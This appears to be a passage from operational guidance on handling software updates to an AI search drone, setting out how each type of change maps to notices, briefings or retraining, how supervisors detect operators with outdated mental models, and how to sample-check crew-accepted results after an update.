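The record needs a line for new errors because, as the open-ground result shows, the aircraft can start missing people it used to find even when the average has not changed. The writers can also use the record to see which lines of the crew's documentation to replace. A shared manual like the one Search proposes would need updating in the same way.

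The type of change then determines the response.

| Change | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crews would be safe if they forgot about it | Written notice | The battery reading moves to another corner of the screen |
| Crews have to do something different that they already know how to do | Briefing, then a few prediction questions | The aircraft now beats walkers in woodland, so it should go there first |
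| The AI fails where crews rely on it, or acts in a new way in an emergency | New joint session, then a full test | It misses people in long grass; it lands at once if the radio link drops |
| The supplier cannot say what changed | New joint session, and a trial period in which crews check everything | A retrained model arrives with only an average score |

The organisation should first try its planned response to a change on two or three operators. If they fail the questions after a briefing, all operators need a training session. Returning to version 4.2 and moving a crew between aircraft that run different versions also count as changes.

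A supervisor can find operators with an outdated mental model by asking them what the AI will do in situations where the old and new versions behave differently, such as a lost radio link.

| The operator predicts | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| It lands at once | Up to date | Nothing |
| It searches for five more minutes, then flies home | Still thinking of 4.2 | Show the two versions side by side in the simulator |
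| Something else | Never knew either rule | Teach the rule from the beginning |

Mission records can also show this. A coordinator who still sends walkers into the woods first, or still accepts every "area clear" report from a meadow, is working as if the aircraft had not changed. If an update should have changed how operators check the aircraft's work and nobody's checking has changed a month later, they probably didn't read the notice. Operators returning from leave need to look at every version they missed.

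The supplier's tests will miss some changes, so for the first few weeks a colleague should re-examine a random sample of the answers that crews accepted without checking. In the vehicle example, where the new version gets one in seven open-ground pictures wrong, a sample of 20 such pictures has about a 95 percent chance of including an error. Rarer faults need a larger sample, so the re-examination should continue for longer where a single miss could be fatal.
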